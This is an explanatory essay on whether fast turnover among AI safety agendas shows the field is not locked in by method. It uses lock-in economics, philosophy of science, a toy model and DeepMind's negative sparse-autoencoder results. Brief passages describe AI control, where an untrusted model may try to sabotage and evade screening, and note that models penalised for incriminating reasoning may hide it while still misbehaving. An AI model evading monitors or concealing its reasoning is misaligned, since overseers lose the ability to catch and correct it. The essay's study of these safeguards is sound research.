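# Does quick turnover among machine-learning safety agendas show that AI safety research is not locked in?

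## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from doing large unintended harm. It is divided into research agendas, which are named lines of work, each with its own problem and its own account of how solving that problem would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, lists dozens of agendas, with some 800 links to papers and posts. Some agendas occupy whole teams at the large AI companies, while others have a handful of people working on them.

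Attention moves among these agendas quickly. In the last few years it has passed among sparse autoencoders (a tool for reading a model's internal state), AI control (getting safe work out of a model that may be hostile) and chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers). Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, published negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and gave them a lower priority. Agenda turnover is the movement of people, papers and money from one research agenda to another, and it invites a hopeful argument about whether the field is locked in, that is, stuck with a choice because leaving it costs too much:

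1. Researchers left one agenda for another within a year or two.
2. Researchers in a locked-in field could not do that.
3. So AI safety research is not locked in.

The objector accepts step 1 but disputes step 2. Each of these moves took researchers from one kind of experiment on trained neural networks to another. A team that stopped training sparse autoencoders and started testing monitors still ran code on language models and still judged its ideas by the results. The moves show that researchers are free to change agenda, but they don't show whether researchers are free to change method, because none of them tried to. A relevant test case would be a team that spent one year on sparse autoencoders and the next proving theorems about idealised agents. The objection is modest, since it gives no positive evidence that the field is stuck.

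Nobody seems to have published either the argument or the objection in quite this form. Both combine points from several related debates, so it would be unfair to attribute them to anyone in particular. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, contains evidence for both sides. It shows research directions rising, fading or becoming part of ordinary machine learning, while the field as a whole moves from philosophy towards empirical work. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that selection pulls researchers towards easy problems. On his account, newcomers who pick hard problems make no progress and leave, while those who pick easy ones have results to show, so they stay and keep their funding. This resembles the objection, but Wentworth distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, and he says explicitly that theorists are not the only people who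 make progress on the hard ones.

Two other works come closer to the question of method. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a series of posts, describes AI safety research as having a "causal–mechanistic paradigm" with two unstated assumptions. The first is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for present techniques to remain relevant as capabilities grow. The second is that this structure can support reliable claims about safety. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe AI research as a whole as a monoculture built on deep learning.

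### The agendas

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small neural network meant to make a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers in which it processes text, easier to read. A single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features, drawn from a large set, and researchers hope that each feature matches one concept a person can recognise. In the simplest version, an encoder turns the activations *x* into a feature list *f*, a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂*, and training minimises |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|. The first term penalises lost information, and the second pushes most features to zero. If the features are good, researchers could look for the ones that go with deception. A **linear probe** is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one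 labelled property, such as whether a statement is false. A researcher using a probe has to know beforehand what to look for, whereas SAEs appealed partly because they might find things that nobody had thought to label.

Researchers in **AI control** assume that a model may be misaligned and may actively try to get round its safeguards, and they ask how to get useful and safe work from it anyway. Often, a weaker model that the developers trust screens every action of a stronger model they don't trust and passes the suspicious ones to a human. To test such a protocol, one group has a model attempt sabotage while another runs the safeguards. The researchers then measure how much sabotage got through and how much useful work still got done.

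Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Arb Research notes that the approach relies on the written reasoning faithfully reflecting the process that produces the answer, and on training not making it obscure. If developers penalise a model for incriminating thoughts, it may learn to leave them out and still misbehave.

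All of this is empirical machine-learning safety research, in which researchers train, probe, test or modify neural networks and judge ideas by experimental results. Arb Research estimates the size of each agenda in full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person working full time). It puts sparse coding, its heading for SAEs, at 50 to 100 FTEs, control at 5 to 50, and chain-of-thought monitoring at 10 to 100. The ranges are wide because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

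**Agent foundations** is the mathematical study of goal-directed agents and their reasoning, decisions and goals. A typical question is whether an agent that rewrites itself can be sure that its successor will keep the same goals. Researchers hope to learn what any aligned agent must be like, whatever it is made of, and which designs are impossible, and eventually to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. The work produces definitions and theorems, and experiments on current language models would usually not settle its questions. Even insiders disagree about how far the results apply to AI systems now being built. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, an early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to those systems.

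**Other formal approaches.** "Formal approaches" means all safety research whose main products are definitions, theorems and proofs. It includes agent foundations and verification with proved guarantees. In guaranteed-safe AI, for instance, an AI system produces code or a control policy, together with a quantitative guarantee that the code or policy meets a formal specification, given a mathematical model of the world. A "gatekeeper" of this kind would let through only actions it could prove safe. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, groups formal verification with decision theory, embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) and control theory. Control theory is the engineering mathematics of stable systems and has little to do with AI control.

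The empirical agendas share a research method, meaning a way of producing and checking results, that separates them from the formal agendas. What an agenda studies does not determine its method. For example, Arb Research lists an agenda called heuristic explanations, whose researchers study neural networks and want predictions about their outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. Certifying that accuracy requires a proof, so the agenda belongs with the formal approaches. A move from SAEs to heuristic explanations would therefore be a change of method, even though the topic would still be neural networks.

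### Path dependence and lock-in

A field is path dependent if its allocation of resources today depends on the order of past events, and not only on the present merits of each approach. For example, AI safety research is path dependent if it would look different today had a different paper appeared first, even if every approach had the same merits it has now. Lock-in is a narrower term for a path-dependent state that persists because it is hard to leave, even if an alternative would now be better.

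*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, uses "lock-in" only for cases in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach, while *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses it in a milder sense, for choices that are difficult to reverse. The difference matters a lot for step 2 of the argument, because one departure refutes the claim that nobody can leave, but a few people can leave despite the difficulty while the field as a whole stays where it is. The milder sense suits research better, because hardly anything strictly prevents a scientist from taking up another method.

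Suppose a photographer buys her first camera because it is on sale, and the maker's lenses fit only its own cameras. Each lens she buys gives her more reason to stay with the brand, and so do her friends at the camera club, who use the same brand and lend her their lenses. This is an example of increasing returns, the tendency of an option to become more attractive as more people adopt it or as one person invests more in it. Ten years later a rival brings out a camera that would suit her better, but her switching cost would be replacing six lenses and relearning the controls. If that cost keeps her with her brand, she is locked in. For a researcher or an organisation, a switching cost is whatever they lose in time, skill, output or funding by changing agenda or method.

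Over the same ten years she may have gone from weddings to birds to the night sky. It would be a mistake to conclude from these changes of subject that she could easily change brands, and according to the objection, the hopeful argument makes the same mistake.

The sale, the lenses and the club have counterparts in larger systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* lists small or contingent events, sunk costs and coordination effects among the sources of lock-in, along with organisational routines and governance arrangements. It adds that these often matter more than technical superiority.

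### Where a field could be stuck

The photographer is locked in by her lenses, but a research field could be locked in by its method, its tools or its researchers' training, and lock-in would look different in each case.

Lock-in at the level of method would affect what counts as a result. Researchers would turn every question into an experiment on a trained network, including questions that a proof or a careful definition would answer better, because referees and funders know how to judge experiments. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) describes how referees trained in the existing formalism make it easy to publish small advances within it and hard to publish a radical alternative, and how grant agencies prefer proposals with preliminary results. His case studies come from physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences, so they suggest where to look for lock-in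 in AI safety but don't show whether it exists there.

Research could also be locked in by its tools. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* points out that an interpretability researcher who works on weights and activations assumes a fixed architecture, and beneath it a fixed operating system and computing hardware. Platforms such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips, hide those layers. Researchers locked in this way might be willing to run experiments on a different kind of AI system but lack the libraries, open models or hardware to do so. Proponents of one small agenda in Arb Research's list have a similar worry, that probes and related techniques would not carry over if later AI systems ran on something like brain-inspired hardware.

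Lock-in can also come from researchers' training. Mabrok observes that graduate training is an apprenticeship in existing methods, and that years of investment in one framework give a researcher strong reasons to stay in it even if a better one exists. In AI safety, this kind of lock-in would look like people who believed formal work mattered more but could not do it, or organisations that wanted to hire for it but found only machine-learning engineers. Wentworth thinks that headway on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, an engineer who became convinced that agent foundations was more promising would still need a long period of unpaid study. Some readers dispute his picture of the field's recruits. One reviewer of his post said Wentworth was simply wrong about the technical background of scholars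 at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers.

One of these levels can change while another stays the same. A laboratory could replace its software within a year and still do the same sort of experiment. A mathematician trained differently from its staff could join and might well end up running experiments too. In that case, the laboratory would have a varied workforce but a single method.

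Lock-in as defined above also doesn't require error. It requires only that the state would persist even if a better alternative existed, and perhaps none does. The photographer's brand may be the best on the market, and she would still have to give up six lenses to leave it. Wentworth is hostile to the field's choices, but he similarly allows that, on his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on. Mabrok, however, builds error into his definition. He gives every scientific framework *f* an explanatory cost *C(f)*, which is higher the more the framework leaves unexplained, the harder it is to compute with and the more it obscures. Science is then in a trap when small changes to the present framework bring almost no improvement although a very different one would do better: *C(f*_now*)* > *C(f\*)*, where *f\** is the best framework available.

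So a field can be locked into the better option. This harms the field only if another option becomes better and its researchers cannot switch. Someone who thinks that experiments on neural networks are the best available route to safe AI can therefore fully accept the objection.

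## What can turnover among agendas tell us about lock-in at the level of method?

The theory of lock-in comes largely from two economists, Paul David and W. Brian Arthur, who were writing about machines. Both describe markets where the outcome is stuck even though everyone is free to choose. This is directly relevant to step 2 of the hopeful argument, the claim that researchers in a locked-in field could not change agenda within a year or two.

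### Keyboards and typists

David (1985) asked in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* why the top row of letters on a keyboard still begins with QWERTY. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine until its typebars jammed less often, which gave him something close to this layout. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

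David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed for the Remington layout from the beginning. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could easily find typists who knew its layout, and a typing course was more useful to a typist if offices had matching machines. David calls this technical interrelatedness. The cost of using QWERTY also fell as more people adopted it, a form of increasing returns. Retraining typists on another layout was expensive, so the investment in their training was close to irreversible.

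Unlike the typists, the makers could change layout at little cost, because their newer mechanisms worked with any arrangement of keys. They changed to suit the typists, so their flexibility helped to lock in one layout. If retooling had been expensive, some makers would presumably have stayed with the Ideal layout for longer. Someone who watched only the factories in 1900 would have seen firms switch layouts easily and might have concluded that the choice was still open.

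Whether QWERTY is a bad layout is a separate dispute. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which switching to the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *Path Dependence*, an overview of the debate, Puffert reports that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found those experiments dubious and preferred ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) goes further and finds that QWERTY and its international variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY to win. That account, in which changes were cheap on one side of the market and expensive on the other, is the part that matters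 for research agendas, and it could be right even if QWERTY is a good keyboard.

### Why newcomers join the leader

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models the process mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, and each adopter chooses whichever offers more when they arrive.

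In Puffert's numerical version, people who prefer B get 10 from B and 8 from A when nobody has adopted either, and people who prefer A get the reverse. Each option's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, it gives a higher payoff even to those who prefer B. Every newcomer then joins A regardless of preference, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this point as an absorbing barrier. Until then, the lead changes at random, so the chance order in which people arrive matters a lot. If A is 7 adopters ahead, it will win two times out of three.

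Arthur adds that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily change the outcome. Suppose A is 100 adopters ahead in the example above. People who naturally prefer B now get 8 more from A. A subsidy of 5 for choosing B would change no one's decision, but a subsidy of 9 would win over all of B's natural supporters at once.

In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) notes that a technology usually exists in several variants, a point that fits research agendas rather well. In 1904, for example, buyers of steam cars could choose among dozens of designs, so the contest between steam and its rivals was between collections of designs. A buyer might have changed his mind between a Stanley and a White every week without considering a petrol car.

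David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends the theory from machines to organisations by comparing durable capital equipment with the information channels and codes that an organisation needs. In a laboratory, these would include a shared codebase, a vocabulary and a common idea of what a finished result looks like. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he later suggests that economists resisted historical economics because of "sunk cost hysteresis", meaning that their past investment in one way of thinking continued to hold them. The objector suspects something similar of AI safety, although David was hardly a neutral judge, since economists were resisting his own approach.

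### When is lock-in a fault?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), object that writers on path dependence conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest, first-degree path dependence, is that an early choice had lasting effects. A boy who parts his hair on the left may do so all his life, without harm. In second-degree path dependence, the choice also turned out worse than some alternative, though nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people could have known about a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, then or later, but didn't take it. Only the third kind is a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists have yet to document a convincing case of it in a market.

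Liebowitz and Margolis's main reason is that someone who sees a better option can usually profit by leading people to it. In an example from Arthur, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, but B's payoff rises three times as fast. Each new adopter compares the current payoffs and chooses A, even though B's payoff would have been higher after 30 adoptions. For 100 adopters, the payoffs total 1,450 with A and 1,750 with B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B who foresaw this could pay the early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They also describe a real market that switched away from its early leader. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which recorded for longer, then overtook it within months, and by mid-1979 they were outselling it by more than two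 to one.

It isn't clear how far this reply applies to research. Nobody owns mathematical proof the way Sony owned Betamax, so nobody can subsidise its early users and recover the money from later ones. A charitable foundation could pay early users without expecting a return, but it would have to know which method was better, and researchers disagree about that. If nobody can tell yet, even a bad concentration of effort would be second-degree path dependence, which people may regret later but could not have avoided, and the objector need not claim more than this.

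The dispute is partly over what "lock-in" means. Puffert explains that David and Arthur use it for a stable outcome that people cannot remedy if it is inefficient, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis define it differently. To criticise AI safety researchers for their choice of method, one would have to show both that the method is locked in, in David and Arthur's sense, and that a feasible route to a better method exists, and turnover among agendas is not evidence of such a route.

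### Levels within a science

Philosophers of science have their own reasons to think that a science can change at one level while staying the same at another. Thomas Kuhn divided scientific work into normal and revolutionary phases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, researchers in a normal phase neither question nor seriously test their paradigm, the framework they share. They use it to solve problems, and begin to debate its principles only when resistant problems persist or pile up. Normal science doesn't have to be slow on this account. Researchers could take up a problem, solve it or tire of it, and start on another within the year, and their work would still count as normal science.

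Imre Lakatos distinguished the levels more sharply. In his account, a research programme has a hard core that its members agree to leave alone and a protective belt of further assumptions that they alter when predictions fail. PhilPapers' *Research Programs* describes changes to the belt as shifts between phases of the same programme. For AI safety, the hard core might include the two assumptions about the structure of AI systems that *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* attributes to the field. The belt would include the hope that a sparse autoencoder's features match human concepts, which a researcher could abandon while keeping both assumptions.

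Lakatos's account fits only loosely, because he was describing sequences of theories and an experimental method is not a theory. He called a change to the protective belt progressive if it led to novel predictions and degenerate if it merely patched a failure. Turnover alone does not show which kind of change a run of new agendas represents.

Lakatos's remarks on testing apply more directly. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he imagines that the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank tracks satellites around a distant radio star and that their positions contradict the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could reject either the theory of gravity or the theory of radio-optics they used to turn signals into positions. The observation shows only that the two theories conflict, so the astronomers have to decide which to treat as background knowledge and which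 to test.

Researchers face the same choice when an experiment on sparse autoencoders goes badly. They can conclude that the autoencoder is a poor tool, or that experiments of this kind are a poor way to judge tools. Those who respond by moving to another experimental agenda have drawn the first conclusion, and they relied on the experimental method to reach it. Their trust in the method may well be justified, but changing agendas does not test it. Lakatos warned that progress sometimes depends on overthrowing background knowledge.

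Larry Laudan thought Lakatos's hard core was too rigid. In 1977 he proposed research traditions instead, which include commitments about method but can change more freely. He went further in *Science and Values* (1984), arguing that theories, methods and aims all help to justify one another, that none is the foundation of the others, and that scientists usually revise them at different times.

If theories and methods change at different times, a change of agenda needn't involve a change of method, as the objector says. But then the method isn't fixed either, and a field could replace it piece by piece without a crisis. An interpretability team might, for instance, start to demand a proof of how accurate its explanations are while still studying the same networks. Laudan also held that judging methods requires extensive empirical research, although *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values*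 criticizes his own model of such a judgment as mostly traditional philosophical analysis.

### A model with two levels

A small model makes the relation between the levels exact. All its numbers are illustrations and not estimates of the real field. Suppose that 90 researchers do experiments on neural networks and 10 do formal work. Newcomers arrive one at a time and nobody leaves. Each newcomer joins a method with a probability proportional to its size raised to the power *a*, so the chance of joining formal work is

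P(formal) = 10ᵃ / (10ᵃ + 90ᵃ) = 1 / (1 + 9ᵃ).

The exponent *a* sets how strongly size attracts newcomers. At *a* = 0, size makes no difference, and a newcomer has a 50% chance of choosing formal work. At *a* = 1, the chance is 10%, the same as formal work's present share. At *a* = 1.5, 9ᵃ is 27, so the chance is 1 in 28, or about 3.6%.

David illustrates the case *a* = 1 with a Pólya urn, which holds coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The colours' shares fluctuate a good deal at first, then settle, and can settle almost anywhere. For stronger attraction, David cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues that, under unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share goes to 100% with probability one. This condition holds for any *a* above 1.

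At *a* = 1, the expected share of the field doing formal work stays at 10%, however large the field becomes. At *a* = 1.5, if newcomers arrive exactly in line with the odds, only two or three of the next hundred will choose formal work, and its share will fall to about 6%. The formal group never shrinks, since nobody leaves, but it levels off at 22 or 23 people even if the field grows to thousands.

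Suppose 70 of the 90 experimental researchers start on sparse autoencoders, 10 on control and 10 on chain-of-thought monitoring. Two years later, 10 work on sparse autoencoders, 70 on control and 10 on monitoring, so two thirds of them have changed agenda. The formula uses only the total for each method, 90 experimental and 10 formal, so a newcomer's chance of joining formal work is still 10% at *a* = 1 and 3.6% at *a* = 1.5, however often the 90 switch among these agendas.

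This result depends on newcomers choosing a method first and then an agenda. If they choose an agenda directly, and each agenda attracts them according to its own size, the split of the 90 can matter. The table compares the two versions at *a* = 1.5, with formal work counted as a single agenda of 10 people.

| Autoencoders / control / monitoring | Chance of formal work, method chosen first | Chance of formal work, agenda chosen directly |
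| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 / 0 / 0 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 70 / 10 / 10 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 / 70 / 10 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 30 / 30 / 30 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Even when newcomers choose an agenda directly, moving 60 people from autoencoders to control does not change the chance that they choose formal work. Formal work gains only when the experimental researchers spread out more evenly, because each of their agendas is then smaller and attracts fewer newcomers. At *a* = 1, the chance is 10% in every row of both versions. Which version is more realistic depends on what attracts newcomers. Shared software, a large pool of mentors and a wide choice of employers attract people to the method as a whole, whereas a fashionable problem attracts them to one agenda.

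### How much evidence is turnover?

In the model, turnover and lock-in can coexist. Turnover could still be evidence against lock-in, because the two might rarely occur together. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of fast turnover if the method is locked in divided by its probability if the method is not. Multiplying the prior odds of lock-in by this ratio gives the new odds.

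Suppose, again for illustration, that fast turnover has a probability of 0.8 under lock-in and 0.7 without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, so someone who began with 50% confidence in lock-in should move to about 53%. Fast turnover would then be very weak evidence for lock-in.

Other assumptions give other answers, as the next table shows for someone who starts at 50%.

| Probability of turnover with lock-in | Probability of turnover without lock-in | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of lock-in |
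| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 67% |

Step 2 of the hopeful argument amounts to the top row, where a locked-in field almost never shows fast turnover. That would be reasonable if the shared tools were rigid, so that software, data and skills built up for sparse autoencoders were of no use for control, and a newcomer to either needed years to build them up again. Researchers would then be stuck in their agendas as well as in their method. If they still changed agenda every year or two, they would be readily abandoning large investments, which would be evidence against the idea that past investment holds them in place.

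Now suppose the tools are flexible, so that the same open models, code libraries and engineering skills serve every experimental agenda. Switching between two agendas then takes perhaps a few weeks of reading, so turnover is likely. But sharing tools also makes the method harder to leave, since a researcher who turns to proofs gives up all these tools at once, and each new agenda that adopts them adds to what she would lose. Frequent turnover and lock-in would then have a common cause, much as the typewriter makers could retool cheaply while typists could not leave the layout. This is the reason to put the probability of turnover slightly higher under lock-in than without it.

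A much larger gap, such as the one in the bottom row, is hard to defend because AI safety is a young field whose object of study changes with each new model, and researchers would probably change agendas often even if every method were open to them. Counting the episodes separately doesn't help much either. If the turn away from sparse autoencoders, the growth of control and the growth of chain-of-thought monitoring were three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.14, together they would move someone from 50% to 60%. But flexible tools would make all three likely at once, so the second and third add very little to the first.

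### What would discriminate

Better evidence would come from events that are much more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. The most direct is movement between methods. One could count the experienced researchers who switch from experiments to proofs, or back, and compare them with those who only change agenda. In a field of 90 experimental and 10 formal researchers, if 30 experimental researchers changed agenda in a year and chose new work in proportion to its size, regardless of method, roughly three would move to formal work. Several years with none would be evidence of lock-in. Steady movement in both directions would be strong evidence against it, far stronger than any amount of turnover among experimental agendas. The count should include moves such as the one from sparse autoencoders to heuristic explanations, which change the method but not the topic.

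Few researchers might switch methods simply because few want to, so we also need to know how much they lose by switching. They may go months without publishable results, take a lower salary and have a worse chance of the next grant or job. Studies of other sciences have measured some losses of this kind. If switching is rare and the losses are large, lock-in could be the reason, but if the losses are small, researchers are probably staying because they prefer to. A survey of how easily people moved from interpretability to control wouldn't settle this, because it would repeat the hopeful argument's mistake of treating a change of agenda as a change of method.

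In Arthur's model, newcomers follow their own preferences before the threshold and all join the leader beyond it, so one place to look for lock-in is the mix of entrants. The proportions alone can't distinguish the two cases, since 95 out of 100 newcomers might go into experimental work because 95 wanted to. One would have to record preferences separately from choices, for instance by asking applicants to training programmes which kind of work they would do if pay, mentoring and career prospects were equal. If 30 of the 100 named formal work and 5 went into it, the gap of 25 would be a sign that the size of the experimental field was overriding their preferences. Applicants have already read the field's literature, however, and may have adjusted their preferences to the jobs on offer, in which case the survey would understate the gap.

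Finally, **the response to targeted money** could help show whether a field is locked in. If it is not, slightly better terms for positions in formal work should persuade a few more people to accept, and still better terms should attract more. In a locked-in field, modest offers should attract hardly anyone, and applications should jump once an offer covers the whole gap, as with the subsidies of 5 and 9 in Arthur's model. Varying the size of the offers would therefore be more informative than running one programme and seeing whether it fills its places.

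Funders could also vary how many people they pay to move together. In Arthur's example, all the drivers on an island have settled on one side of the road, and a small reward for any single driver who changes sides would be useless. A researcher who moves alone to formal work may likewise lose her collaborators and referees, while one who moves with nineteen others takes some of them with her. If offers to groups succeeded where equally generous offers to individuals failed, the obstacle would be coordination, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider remediable. If generous offers of both kinds failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the switching costs might be higher still, or the researchers might have judged, for good reasons, that formal work was not worth doing.

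## How quickly has work moved between sparse autoencoders, control and reasoning-trace monitoring?

It is only partly true that researchers left one agenda for another within a year or two, though the hopeful argument relies on this claim and the objector grants it. One prominent team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders about 17 months after the paper that made them popular, but it moved to other interpretability projects, not to control. Across the field, at least as many people probably worked on sparse autoencoders in 2025 as in 2024.

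### The rise of sparse autoencoders

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and found that people could interpret many of the features. It was unclear then whether the technique would work on a model large enough to be useful. In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were already using.

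Arb Research's annual surveys give a rough idea of how fast sparse autoencoders spread. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), has no entry for them. It mentions Anthropic's features among the year's results in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes, and gives a rough estimate of 80 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for that whole area. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, has a separate entry for sparse autoencoders, which lists 10 to 50 FTEs and describes the funders as "everyone, roughly". By then OpenAI had extracted features from GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

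### DeepMind's experiment

By early 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders and still could not say how well they worked. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder's features against. The team therefore chose a practical task on which to compare autoencoders with ordinary methods. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as ambitious as finding deception, they should already help with something simpler.

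The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for help in doing harm, whether or not the model refused. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply anyway, to some harmful prompts. It also rewrote some prompts so that they looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in a nasty text.

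This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they differed in kind from anything in the training set. They came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks and two innocent rewordings that the team had kept out of training. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the team read its activations at layer 20.

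The comparison was between two kinds of classifier. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, while a sparse probe uses only *k* of the autoencoder's features, where *k* might be 1 or 20.

The team expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier can learn the true signal, noise that holds only for particular training examples, or spurious correlations that hold throughout the training datasets but not elsewhere. With enough data it will not fit the noise, so its performance out of distribution depends on whether it learned the signal or the spurious correlations. A dense probe can build a spurious rule from thousands of numbers, whereas the sparse probe had only a few features that stood for concepts such as violence or danger, which should have made such a rule much less likely.

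The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team scored the dense probe by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. A sparse probe with a single feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fitted the training set and did well on the validation set, but it was distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution. From about five features upwards, the sparse probes came close to the dense one but generally remained slightly worse.

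The Gemma Scope autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, not chat. To check whether this put them at a disadvantage, the team fine-tuned them on conversations with the model, which closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new autoencoders on chat did no better than fine-tuning the old ones.

A further test suggests that some of the trouble came from information the autoencoders had discarded. The team trained linear probes on the decoder's approximation of the original activations and compared them with probes on the real activations. The approximation lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 out of distribution, roughly 27 times as much. Fine-tuning reduced the out-of-distribution loss only to 0.039.

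Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data, though it had not set out to test them for this. In an early run, one of the best features for telling the two datasets apart responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas the harmful examples were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well using punctuation. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false cues. They add that another group had found similar flaws in datasets by simpler means.

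### What the team decided, and why

Smith and colleagues call their probing results disheartening but say these alone would not have made them change course. Other groups had reported failures at about the same time with other kinds of probing, making models forget things and steering their behaviour. The clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as recognising text as a regular expression. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

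The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being, but kept them as a tool. It mentioned debugging as a promising use and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on their main faults. Although the team speculated that the interpretability community had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, much of the same post is about improving them. One section describes a change to the training penalty that removes most of the features that fire on too many inputs but slightly reduces accuracy.

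The team was also unsure what the experiment had shown. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help a sparse probe much. Or it may be a simple combination that these particular autoencoders had failed to learn, which better training might fix. The team was no longer confident that an ideal autoencoder would beat a dense probe out of distribution.

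The team next planned to work on model diffing (finding out what fine-tuning changes inside a model), on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive in order to study them, and on models that reason in writing. Only the last is close to chain-of-thought monitoring. By December 2025 the team was arguing for what it called pragmatic interpretability, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes as using lightweight tools such as probes on concrete safety problems.

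### Was the autoencoder at fault?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed in the comments about what the experiment had tested. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts people can understand, a sparse probe built on it might do no better on new prompts than a dense one. That would depend on whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification rather than autoencoders. Marks thought the negative result was worth having, but he took it as a limitation of interpretability more generally, on a task where there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

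He thought a better test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this in earlier work, stopping a classifier from relying on gender without any data that separated gender from what they wanted to predict. He conceded that deleting gendered words, a much cruder method, had since done well on the same task, and that this made him less confident that his approach would work on harder ones.

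A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing experiment was just one factor in the decision, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. Still, developers want to detect harmful intent. He said a slightly worse score than the dense probe's would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Marks accepted that much of the other evidence was reasonable, and agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

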